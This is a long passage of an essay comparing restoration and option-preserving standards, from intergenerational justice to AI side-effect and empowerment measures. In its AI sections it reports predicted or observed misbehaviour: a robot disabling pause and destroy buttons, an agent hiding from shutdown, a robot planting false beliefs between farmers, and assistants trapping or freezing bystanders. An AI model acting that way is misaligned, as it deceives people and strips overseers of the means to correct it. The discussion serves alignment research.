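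Howarth's rule is easier to apply because those who want to substitute must show compelling evidence that both present and later people would benefit. In his later essay, he argues that people may burn oil if they invest enough of the proceeds in wind and solar power to provide the same energy services afterwards. But if scientists expected 5°C of warming and could not predict its effects, nobody could calculate fair compensation, so people would have to prevent the warming instead.

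### A world of plastic trees

Barry's 1997 essay "Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice" considers an extreme case of substitution, in which people are content to walk on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead. Barry thought that something horrible would have happened to these people if they did not miss real grass, trees and birds.

Zwarthoed (2016), in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, describes a world in which earlier generations have wiped out all other living things, perhaps to make life more comfortable. Machines do the work that plants and animals once did, people are as rich as today's Western middle class, and they like their surroundings. Nothing is wrong with this world if all we owe later people is the satisfaction of their preferences. We could instead owe them the means to live well by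 our own ideas of a good life, but Barry thought it presumptuous to make that choice for them. He concluded that we owe them the opportunity to live good lives as they conceive them.

According to *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a set of course notes on the essay, Barry thought the opportunity left to later generations should include clean water, education and other vital needs, as well as a world not wholly given over to consumer satisfaction. In his view, the living must leave an equal chance only for as many people as there are now, and later generations are responsible for the consequences if they choose to increase their population.

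Barry recognized that his view needed a measure of opportunities, and he considered the two obvious ones. If we count options, the treeless world involves no loss as long as it has enough new ones. In Zwarthoed's example, people lose the golden-cheeked warbler but gain a vaccine against the common cold. If we value the set by its best option, there is no loss either, because people have come to like plastic trees best. Barry concluded that measuring opportunities needed more work.

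When we don't know what later generations will prefer, leaving them a larger set of options makes it more likely that they will find something they want. Zwarthoed replies that what we leave people also shapes what they want. If we left them a single option, they might learn to be satisfied with it. We could still count the loss with Foster's effective freedom if we included our own fondness for living trees among the possible preferences. But we could do the same for every taste anyone has ever had, and Zwarthoed thinks it unreasonable to ask each generation to preserve every way of life people once valued.

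Zwarthoed turns instead to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a person needs adequate options to be autonomous. Raz gave two examples of people who lack autonomy. A man trapped for life in a pit with enough food and water can make only trivial choices, and a woman on an island with a dangerous animal can think only of escaping it. Adequate options must avoid both extremes and be varied, but they need not be numerous. For Raz, options are varied enough if people could use all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining, feeling affection and thinking, and are also free to leave a capacity undeveloped.

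The treeless world seems to pass this test, since people there can exercise in gyms, study mathematics and look at art. Zwarthoed therefore argues for a stricter test, that people must be able to develop each capacity to its fullest, and suggests that they may need other living things to do so. In one experiment, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing in artificial surroundings. Some psychologists also think that nature gives people clearer feedback than society does about what they can control.

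This evidence is weak, as Zwarthoed partly concedes. The studies compare people with more and less contact with nature, all of whom live in a world that still contains it. An artificial setting might also reproduce whatever helped the students. She suggests, more interestingly, that living things matter because no person designed them. In Nehring and Puppe's terms, "alive and not made by people" would be an attribute that no plastic tree can have. A diversity measure could then record the loss, but only if somebody had already given that attribute weight. The stricter version of the test may also require too much, because almost any demanding pursuit could develop some capacity a little further.

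Zwarthoed also asks whether it would be enough to cut down the trees and keep their seeds in a bank. This might meet the restoration standard, since later people could regrow the forest, but she thinks it would not leave them the same option. Someone who has walked in a forest can decide whether she wants one, but someone who has never seen a tree has little reason to spend years planting them.

### Humanity's potential as a set of futures

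Writers on the long-term future ask a similar question about humanity as a whole. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. He later added that because we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, preserving our ability to recognise value and act on it is worth a great deal.

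In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord explains humanity's potential as the set of futures still open to it. An existential catastrophe destroys that potential. Ord deliberately does not specify how the set determines the potential's value, but he mentions two possibilities.

One measure values the set of possible futures by the best future in it. This applies the indirect utility rule to humanity instead of a consumer, and it has the same weakness. If a disaster closed off every future except the best, humanity would have lost nothing by this measure. Another measure is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy, which allows for how hard each future is to reach. Suppose the best future is worth 100, but even the best policy would now have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The set is then worth 100 by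 the first measure and 0.1 by the second.

The second measure resembles Arrow's expected value of the best option, because a policy can respond to what people learn. But neither measure gives any weight to how many futures there are or how much they differ. Humanity's potential in Ord's sense is therefore different from freedom of choice in Weikard's sense. A world government that ran everybody's life could preserve humanity's potential if it might one day choose a splendid future, even though almost nobody under it would have any options.

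### Viatopia and radical optionality

Both of Ord's measures describe what humanity could achieve if it chose well. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) doubts that it will. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future it can then expect is only a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would make that future 20 percentage points more likely, an expected gain of 2% of the best future's value. Guaranteeing that a surviving humanity reached the best future would add 90% of that value with 80% probability, an expected gain of 72%. If these numbers are even roughly right, how people choose among the open futures matters much more than whether the best one is still available.

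MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Such a society would probably face very little existential risk, allow many moral views to flourish, have many futures still open, and make major decisions by careful reflection. Viatopia is a version of the option standard that also requires people to be able to choose well.

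His proposals for "keeping our options open" include preventing autocracy after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives, governing the use of space, making some commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing AI's rapid self-improvement.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) sets out LawAI's recommended strategy, which has a shorter horizon and a narrower set of choosers. The aim is for democratic governments to have as many options as possible for dealing with transformative AI. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the dangers are obvious may be unable to respond well. Detailed rules made too early are also hard to change. The personal computer made a 1992 American law on home audio recording largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

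The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on this capacity. Given what is at stake, they think a measure could be worth paying for even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. They worry about harming innovation, but expect their proposals to do very little harm.

These options belong only to governments. When a government gains the power to halt an AI project, the developers lose the assurance that they can continue. Citizens gain only to the extent that they control the government, so much of the argument depends on the government being democratic. Delaying strict rules can also remove an option, because if companies build transformative AI in the meantime, nobody can later choose a world in which it was never built. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research anyway, and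 that a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and seriously endangers the public.

### Limits of keeping options open

Nobody can preserve every option for ever, because using one often uses up others. A barrel of oil can heat a house this winter or in a hundred years, but not both. If every generation had to save the oil for the next, nobody would burn it and the option would be worthless. Weikard's student would be in a similar position if she put off choosing a career until she was too old to have one.

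The option standard can meet this objection because it requires a sufficiently rich set of options, not the survival of each one. Howarth lets people burn the oil if they replace what it provided. He also quotes Gifford Pinchot, the first chief of the United States Forest Service, who wrote in 1910 that the living may use what they need provided their descendants are not deprived of what they need. This reply doesn't cover choices that people can make only once and cannot replace, such as whether to create a superintelligent AI. The most people can do with such a choice is wait as long as they are still learning enough to justify the delay.

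Ord and MacAskill have promoted a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before committing itself to one. But someone would have to stop impatient groups from acting first, such as those that want to settle other planets under their own rules. An authority strong enough to do that everywhere might be impossible to remove, so creating it could be the kind of irreversible step that the long reflection is meant to avoid.

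Supporters could reply that the authority's powers should expire on a fixed date, in line with MacAskill's preference for temporary commitments. An expiry date helps only if somebody else is strong enough to make the authority step down. MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, and a society with several centres of power might reflect well enough without a single guardian. But such a society would be less able to stop a group that refused to wait. The choice is probably between kinds of irreversible risk, and an option standard can compare them only by which would leave people more able to change course.

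Options are also worth little if the people in charge would not choose well among them, and the futures that most need changing may be those whose rulers do not want change. This is a problem for the common argument that, because later people will know more and can change course if things go badly, we should make sure humanity survives even if we are unsure whether the future will be good.

Suppose a town builds a dam that is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of 10, or badly, with a value of −10, and that draining the reservoir would bring a bad result back to 0. If the town can't drain it, the dam's expected value is 0. If the town would always drain it when things went badly, the expected value is 5. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a power company takes control of the gates and refuses to open them. If this is equally likely whether the dam turns out well or badly, the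 expected value falls to 3. If it happens only when the dam turns out badly, perhaps because the takeover causes the bad result, the company controls the gates in four-fifths of the bad cases and the expected value is only 1.

The gates work equally well in every version, so a measure based only on what people could do would not capture the difference. MacAskill proposes also working on the choosers, by preventing autocracy and improving how people deliberate. The town could also give those whom a bad dam would hurt the power to open the gates, since they would have the strongest reason to use it.

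## Measures of human options built for AI systems

Some AI researchers want to build a measure of people's options into AI systems, so that the systems protect or increase what people can do. More commonly, a system infers what a person wants and pursues it. This can fail because people act against their own goals, change their minds or haven't yet decided, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal may do damage that nobody can undo. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. The equipment stays broken even if the designers correct the goal immediately.

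Turner and colleagues suggest that a system that stays able to pursue many different goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows what that is. This is close to the argument for flexibility that Kreps formalised, applied to a machine. Other researchers have applied it to the people a machine affects. Both applications require a number the system can work with, so a designer has to settle questions that economists and philosophers could leave open, such as what counts as one option and whose options matter.

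### From one earlier state to many

Early proposals resembled the restoration standard in that they would penalise a software agent for doing anything that stopped it from returning to its starting state. They were made for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested such penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares.

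One of these gridworlds is set in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the agent earns a reward for reaching a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state, so an agent trained to avoid the penalty takes the dish off the belt.

Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and follow both forward in time to catch delayed effects.

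The penalty is also all or nothing. An agent that breaks one vase can't get back to its starting state, so it has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, takes account of every state the agent might reach. Let *R*(*x*, *s*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for being in state *c* instead of the comparison state *b* is then

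*d*(*c*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ*ₛ* max { *R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0 },

which is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| possible states.

Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, and we ignore the agent's position and how long anything takes. There are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is 0.875.

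With a hundred vases, the penalty in this version of the measure is still 0.5 for breaking one vase, but it is 0.999 for breaking ten, so an agent that had broken ten would again have almost no reason to spare the rest. Taking the logarithm of the number of reachable states would avoid this. Each broken vase halves that number, so each would add one bit to the penalty.

### Keeping many goals within reach

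Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main task. Before each action *a*, the agent compares how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after *a*, written *Qᵢ*(*a*), with how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing for a step, written *Qᵢ*(∅). The agent's reward for the action becomes

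*R*(*a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(∅),

where *R*(*a*) is the reward for the main task and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. For example, suppose an agent could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals, and pushing a crate into a corner would reduce one score to 4. The total change is 6 out of 20, so with λ at 0.67, pushing the crate costs the agent 0.2.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had told it about. They think this works because abilities are correlated, so a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals at once. This explanation is plausible in a small gridworld, where every goal concerns the same few squares. Random goals are less certain to protect something as specific as a salmon run.

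The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent expects people to switch it off, hiding from them would increase what it could do later, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. The simplest version of the method still failed a test of this kind because it looked only one step ahead and missed the full effect of disabling an off-switch. Turner and colleagues propose comparing consequences several steps ahead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ automatically as the agent runs.

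Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the *agent* can do. A robot that can open a door at any time therefore loses almost nothing by shutting someone in, even if that person cannot open the door. Similarly, a power company loses almost nothing by closing a dam's gates if it can reopen them.

### Empowerment

To protect people's options, a system needs a measure of what people can do. One candidate is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens afterwards:

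*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the person's action, *S*′ is the later state, *I* is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among actions. If each of *k* actions reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is log₂ *k*.

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect the world, whether or not they can use that influence to get what they want. Suppose a woman in the valley has two buttons, one that opens the dam's gates and one that closes them. If both always work, she has one bit of empowerment. If each does the opposite one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits. If the gates move at random whatever she presses, she has none. If someone has swapped the wires, so that each button always does the opposite of its label, she has one bit, although she will get the wrong result until she notices.

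Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained artificial assistants to increase a person's empowerment without telling them the person's goal. Assistants that knew the goal could still do better. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that this method did worse than an assistant acting at random once a gridworld contained many obstacles. They instead use *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person actually tends to take. This is easier to estimate because an assistant can learn it by watching the person.

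They tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which an assistant passes ingredients to a simulated person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new method, 69 with a random assistant and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average level of success, assuming that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. As with Arrow's measure, this assumption favours whatever the model describes in most detail.

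Myers and colleagues also give the strongest objection, which is that people often use their options by giving up others, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have a reason to obstruct such choices. For example, a couple who have a child have far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having the child. A designer could also reverse the sign of the objective to reduce the influence of political opponents.

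### Tests with language models and real users

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while someone is programming. Typing code that is easy to predict gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where she has a decision to make. The training used only existing programs and a language model's estimates of how likely each piece of text was.

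Eighteen people tried the empowering assistant and an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would rather use, they chose the empowering assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. The empowering assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person versus 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

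The study supports the idea that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but it did not measure whether they had more options. The comparison assistant had no special training, and users may simply have preferred fewer and shorter suggestions. The standard for a predictable passage was also loose and varied between experiments. In tests with simulated programmers, the assistant learned from passages to which the language model assigned a probability of at least 80%, but in the user study the threshold was only about 6%. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which involve fewer consequential decisions than most real projects.

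Others measure the AI's own influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied agents that played text games, browsed the web and used software tools. Agents with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. Actions with high empowerment also marked pivotal moments, which could help people monitor an agent that is gaining control over something important.

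### Bystanders

An assistant that gives its user more options may take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that books the best meeting rooms for a manager and leaves her colleagues with nowhere to meet. The paper defines an assistant as disempowering a bystander if she has less effective empowerment than she would have had with a reference assistant. In the paper's experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

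Yang and colleagues built five-by-five gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander, walls, and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, and when either reached it, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The researchers trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

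| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants trapped bystanders behind boxes or stood on their goals. Others left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The 96% figure came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant modelled her movements as random, so it had less reason to stop her.

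The large difference in the bottom row supports their conclusion that harm to bystanders depends on the assistant's goal as well as its surroundings. The figures near 50% are harder to interpret. Their definition counts a loss of any size, so if they applied it directly, an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could score about 50% by chance. The program that generated the layouts also placed boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the bystander often had more to lose.

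Measures of reachability can miss this kind of harm because a state may remain reachable without depending on anything the bystander does. Suppose the power company opens the dam's gates every spring and closes them every autumn, whatever the townspeople say. Both states of the valley still occur, but the townspeople have no influence over when. Their empowerment over the gates is zero, but a measure based only on whether both states can still occur would show no loss.

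To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of her empowerment and the user's, and tested this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased her empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that no fact determines whose options should come first.

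### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that covers many people and accounts for their mistakes. They imagine a robot with a model of how the world works and how people behave when they have a given goal, which can be any set of world states that somebody might want to bring about. The robot never tries to find out which goals people actually have.

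The measure starts with a person's *goal-attainment capability* for a goal *g*, or *C_g*. This is 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the expected value of *C_g* one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. In effect, *C_g* is the probability that she would reach the goal if it were hers, reduced a little for every step it would take. *C_g* depends on how she would actually behave, so the woman with the swapped buttons would score badly until she found out about the wires.

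Her individual power, in bits, combines these capabilities over all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C_g*^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions that resemble the axioms for freedom rankings. Apart from requiring that power rise continuously with each capability, the conditions are:

- Power depends only on how large the capabilities are, and not on which goals they belong to.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it does not affect which of them offers more power.
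- Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying everything equally does not change how situations rank.
- Power adds up across situations that have nothing to do with each other.

The first three conditions imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. The preference for reliable goals and the condition about delay make each term *C_g* raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. The last condition requires the logarithm.

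Suppose a person has four possible goals she has not yet attained, and let ζ be 2. If she can attain each of them for certain, her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each has a chance of 0.9, the sum is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 and her power is about 1.7 bits. At 0.7 it is just under 1 bit, so four goals with a 70% chance each give her about as much power as two certain ones.

In general, *k* goals that can each be reached with certainty give log₂ *k* bits, so in this case the measure ranks menus exactly as the cardinality rule does. A red car and a blue car give one bit, and so do a car and a train. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the result can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every state in the robot's model as one goal, but the same problem then arises in how finely the model divides states. They also warn that a robot might end up with a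 convenient but inaccurate model and engage in "wishful thinking".

### Combining people's power

If person *h* has power *I_h*, the combined power of everyone is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I_h*),

where ξ sets how much the measure favours people with little power. Among the conditions that lead to this formula are that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person makes no difference.

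When ξ is 1 and all goals are certain, each person adds one divided by her number of goals to the sum, and a smaller sum means more combined power. Two people with two goals each give a sum of 1. If one of them is left with a single goal, she alone adds 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many goals the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham see this as a way to protect a person's last real choice. But two other people can outweigh her loss if each goes from two goals to five. A larger ξ would protect her against gains by more people, but for any fixed ξ, a large enough group could still outweigh her loss.

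The measure does distinguish Cohen's locked room from one whose door stays open, because the robot calculates each person's chances by averaging over what the others might want. Suppose each of the ten prisoners is equally likely to want to leave or stay, and those who want the key draw lots. A prisoner who wants to leave then has about a 20% chance of getting out of Cohen's room and is certain to get out of the other. With ζ at 2, her power is 0.06 bits in Cohen's room and 1 bit in the other. Heitzig and Potham mention that a group's power could also be measured by the goals its members can attain together, but they don't develop the idea. Such a measure might capture a majority's ability to remove a dam.

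The robot's full objective also combines power over time and across uncertain outcomes, favouring steady and predictable power. A designer has to set seven parameters in all. The robot tends to choose actions that score well but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure almost certainly leaves out some important aspect of power. Designers could also use the measure to limit a robot with some other task, by forbidding actions expected to reduce people's power in the long run.

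### How many options to offer

A robot that maximised empowerment would give people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot would not, because it expects people to choose badly from long menus. Suppose each of *k* options leads to a different goal, and a person picks the option she wants with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1). The number β measures how reliably she chooses. At zero she picks at random, and at high values she is almost always right. Her power is then

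*I* = log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ [*e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1)].

A new option increases the first term and reduces the second. The two effects balance when 1/*k* = ζ / (*e*^β + *k* − 1), which gives the best menu size:

*k* = (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β and ζ both at 2, this is about 6.

| Number of options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 |
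| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 8 | 51% | 1.08 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

This answers the objection that counting options ignores the risk of choosing one by accident. It also means a longer menu can give a person less power than some of the same options alone, which almost every freedom ranking rules out. Whether that is an improvement depends on who shortens the menu. A person who finds twenty options confusing can ask for a shorter list, but here the robot shortens it without knowing which options she would miss.

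The best size is also very sensitive to β. It is about 2 when β is 1 and about 19 when β is 3, so a robot that underestimated people's judgement would withhold most of the options they could have handled. The formula also treats all mistakes alike, so taking the wrong shift at the cannery counts as much as ending up in a mine instead of a school.

### Confirmation, manipulation and the off-switch

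Heitzig and Potham derive their other predictions from similarly simple models. They have simulated the approach only on a small scale. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door kept a person from most of the squares. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without learning where the person wanted to go. They call for independent experts to look for ways the approach could fail, and for tests with real people.

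One prediction is that the robot will ask for confirmation before it obeys an irreversible command. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm and starts again whenever her answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would reduce it slightly, because the loss from the extra delay would outweigh the gain from fewer errors. This sensible behavior follows from the measure without a separate rule.

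Other predicted behaviors are less welcome. If people would coordinate better by believing something false about one another, the robot might encourage the false belief. For example, it could tell each of two farmers that the other always keeps their shared irrigation ditch clear, so that both clear it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance through research that only it can understand.

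This model's most troubling prediction is that the robot may disable the buttons that let people pause or destroy it. A person has more power in the model while the robot is helping. Under most assumptions, the robot disables only the destroy button, because a pause interrupts its help only temporarily. But it may disable the pause button too. For example, if a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, a working pause button gives her one more bit, but she loses ten whenever she uses it. The robot therefore keeps the button working only if it expects her to use it less than about a tenth of the time.

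The robot bases all this on its own estimate of how much it helps. If that estimate is wrong, the robot would disable the means people need to correct it. This is partly because measured power must not depend on which goals a person can attain, so being able to destroy a harmful robot counts for no more than any other yes-or-no choice. Heitzig and Potham wanted the robot's willingness to accept correction to emerge from the measure, but a designer who wanted people to keep the option of destroying the robot would have to require it separately.

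## Whether options are better defined than restoration

The restoration standard specifies a particular state that people must be able to bring back, unlike a measure that treats all goals alike. But it has faults too, and the fairest way to compare the two standards is to apply the same tests to both.

### When restoring a state keeps its options

Suppose the townspeople could restore their old valley fully, for almost nothing, within a week of asking. For every livelihood *x* that the valley offered, their options while living beside the dam would include "restore the valley and do *x*". They would lose only the options with deadlines, such as fishing this week's salmon run or taking a job that starts on Monday. So if the same people can restore a past state fully, cheaply and soon, they keep nearly every option it held.

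The argument depends on all of those conditions. If a power company owns the gates, restoring the valley is not on the townspeople's menu. If restoration would use up the town's savings, they cannot both restore the valley and build a school. If it takes fifty years, most of the adults will have missed every deadline that matters to them. The argument also shows only that people keep what they had. If the old valley could barely feed anyone, being able to return to it would not give them a rich menu.

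People can also have many options when they can't restore a past state. The town with the terraces, the cannery and the school can't get its valley back, but it may well have more options than before.

The argument fails if restoration is only partial, because an option usually depends on several features at once. Suppose the town lists ten features of the old valley, and farming, fishing and grazing all need one of them, clean water. If the town restored the other nine, it would have 90% of the list but none of the three livelihoods. It could bring back farming and grazing by restoring only the water, the fields and the pasture, which make up 30% of the list.

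Something similar happens in real rivers. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* combined 66 studies of physically restored streams. The streams did not reliably go back to working as they had. For instance, they still took up less nitrate than the reference streams, so a stream restored to its old shape might still clean the water less well than it once did for the people who relied on it.

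### Every act closes some future

The triviality objection to restoration, which Sunstein illustrated with Jones's game of tennis, applies to options too. A *future* here means a complete history of the world from now on. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon, that closes every future in which Jones spends the afternoon working, while working closes those with tennis and doing nothing closes both kinds. Every act closes some futures, so a rule against closing any future would forbid everything.

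Ranking acts by inclusion doesn't help. When futures are described in this much detail, the futures left after tennis don't overlap with those left after work, so neither set contains the other. The same is true of any two acts open to a person at one moment, so inclusion can't even rank a game of tennis above starting a nuclear war.

The option standard must therefore group similar futures together as one option, just as the restoration standard had to count something less than an exact return as restoration. If the groups are too broad, the standard becomes trivial in the opposite way. For example, if all futures with people in them count as one option, nothing short of extinction closes any option that people could live to use.

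Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, looks for a principled limit on how finely to divide actions when counting them. Carter divides space and time into small units, but Garnett objects that Carter's only reason for doing so is that the calculation would not work otherwise. Garnett would instead count the most specific actions that a person would succeed in performing if she tried. Nobody can make every particle in an arm follow a specified path, so actions described in that much detail are not counted. Ignorance also limits which actions count. A prisoner may be free to press any digits on a combination lock, but he is not free to open the door if he doesn't know the combination.

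This answers the triviality objection, because nobody can aim at one exact future. It also suits the purpose of correcting mistakes, since a way out of a mistake is useless if nobody knows about it. But it makes the number of options depend on how precisely people can control things. If the town fitted a motor that could set the dam's gates at a thousand heights instead of ten, it would have a hundred times as many settings, but this would hardly help people who wanted their valley back.

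### A thousand futures or ten

A non-trivial grain can still leave the ranking of two acts undecided. Suppose the world's nations must choose between two treaties. The strong treaty leaves 1,000 possible futures, all under a single world government, which differ in things like tax rates and where the capital is. The loose treaty leaves only ten, two for each of five political types: a world government, a federation, regional blocs, independent states and self-governing cities.

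| How futures are told apart | Strong treaty | Loose treaty |
|---|---|---|
| By every listed detail | 1,000 | 10 |
| By political type | 1 | 5 |
| By whether people govern themselves at all | 1 | 1 |

The strong treaty wins by the first grain, the loose one by the second, and they tie by the third.

Giving weight to both levels only moves the disagreement to the choice of weights. If each future has a weight of 1 and each political type a weight of *w*, the strong treaty scores 1,000 + *w* and the loose one 10 + 5*w*. The loose treaty scores higher when *w* is above 247.5, but the example gives no basis for choosing *w*. Garnett's rule might cut the strong treaty's thousand futures to the forty that people could deliberately bring about, which would still be more than the loose treaty's ten.

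The choice of grain is less arbitrary if we ask which mistakes people might need to correct. If world government were the mistake, none of the thousand futures would help. If world government were the right choice but people had set the taxes badly, the thousand futures would be more useful than the two that the loose treaty offers. People who know roughly where they might go wrong can therefore choose a suitable grain. Those who worry about unforeseen mistakes have less basis for choosing one, although they have some reason to keep several political types open.

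### What people have to decide first

Neither standard gives a verdict until people have settled several questions.

| Question | Restoration standard | Option standard |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare | Which features of the old state count | How finely to tell options apart |
| How to compare it | How close a copy must be | How much each difference weighs |
| What is enough | How much cost is bearable | How rich a menu must be |
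| When | How long restoration may take | When people will have to choose |
| Who | Who must be able to restore the state | Whose menus count, and how to combine them |

The questions about options are harder, though the two lists are equally long, because the option standard has to combine many people's menus, which may conflict. The restoration standard has a single target no matter how many people want it.

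Garnett's distinction between being free to do a particular thing and having freedom *of* movement helps explain the difference. If two buses go to a park, a person is free to go there as long as she can take one of them. Freedom of movement requires a sufficient range of possible movements, which somebody has to add up. The option standard resembles freedom of movement, while the restoration standard resembles the freedom to go to the park, since one way back is enough.

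Garnett also shows that people who care about freedom can't avoid adding up opportunities. A group that may meet only for five minutes a year on a mountain peak is free to assemble, but it doesn't have freedom of assembly. That freedom requires enough opportunities to meet, though not the ability to meet everywhere, since two groups can't stand in the same spot at once. Governments protect it although nobody has an exact measure of how many opportunities are enough. The option standard's vagueness is therefore a weakness, but not a reason to abandon it.

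Describing things in less detail also affects the two tests in opposite ways. It can only make the restoration test easier to pass, because an old state restored in fine detail is also restored in outline. If the option test requires a fixed number of options, less detail can only make it harder to pass, because merging options never increases their number. A company that wanted to build a dam would therefore describe the old valley coarsely, as "a valley with water in it", and the new jobs in fine detail.

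Until someone tries it, "the town could restore the valley" is as much a prediction as "the fisherman could become a teacher". Restoration is easier to test, though, because one attempt shows whether the town can bring the valley back. Each option in an opportunity set needs its own test, and a person who tries one livelihood may give up the chance to try another.

### A wetland replaced elsewhere

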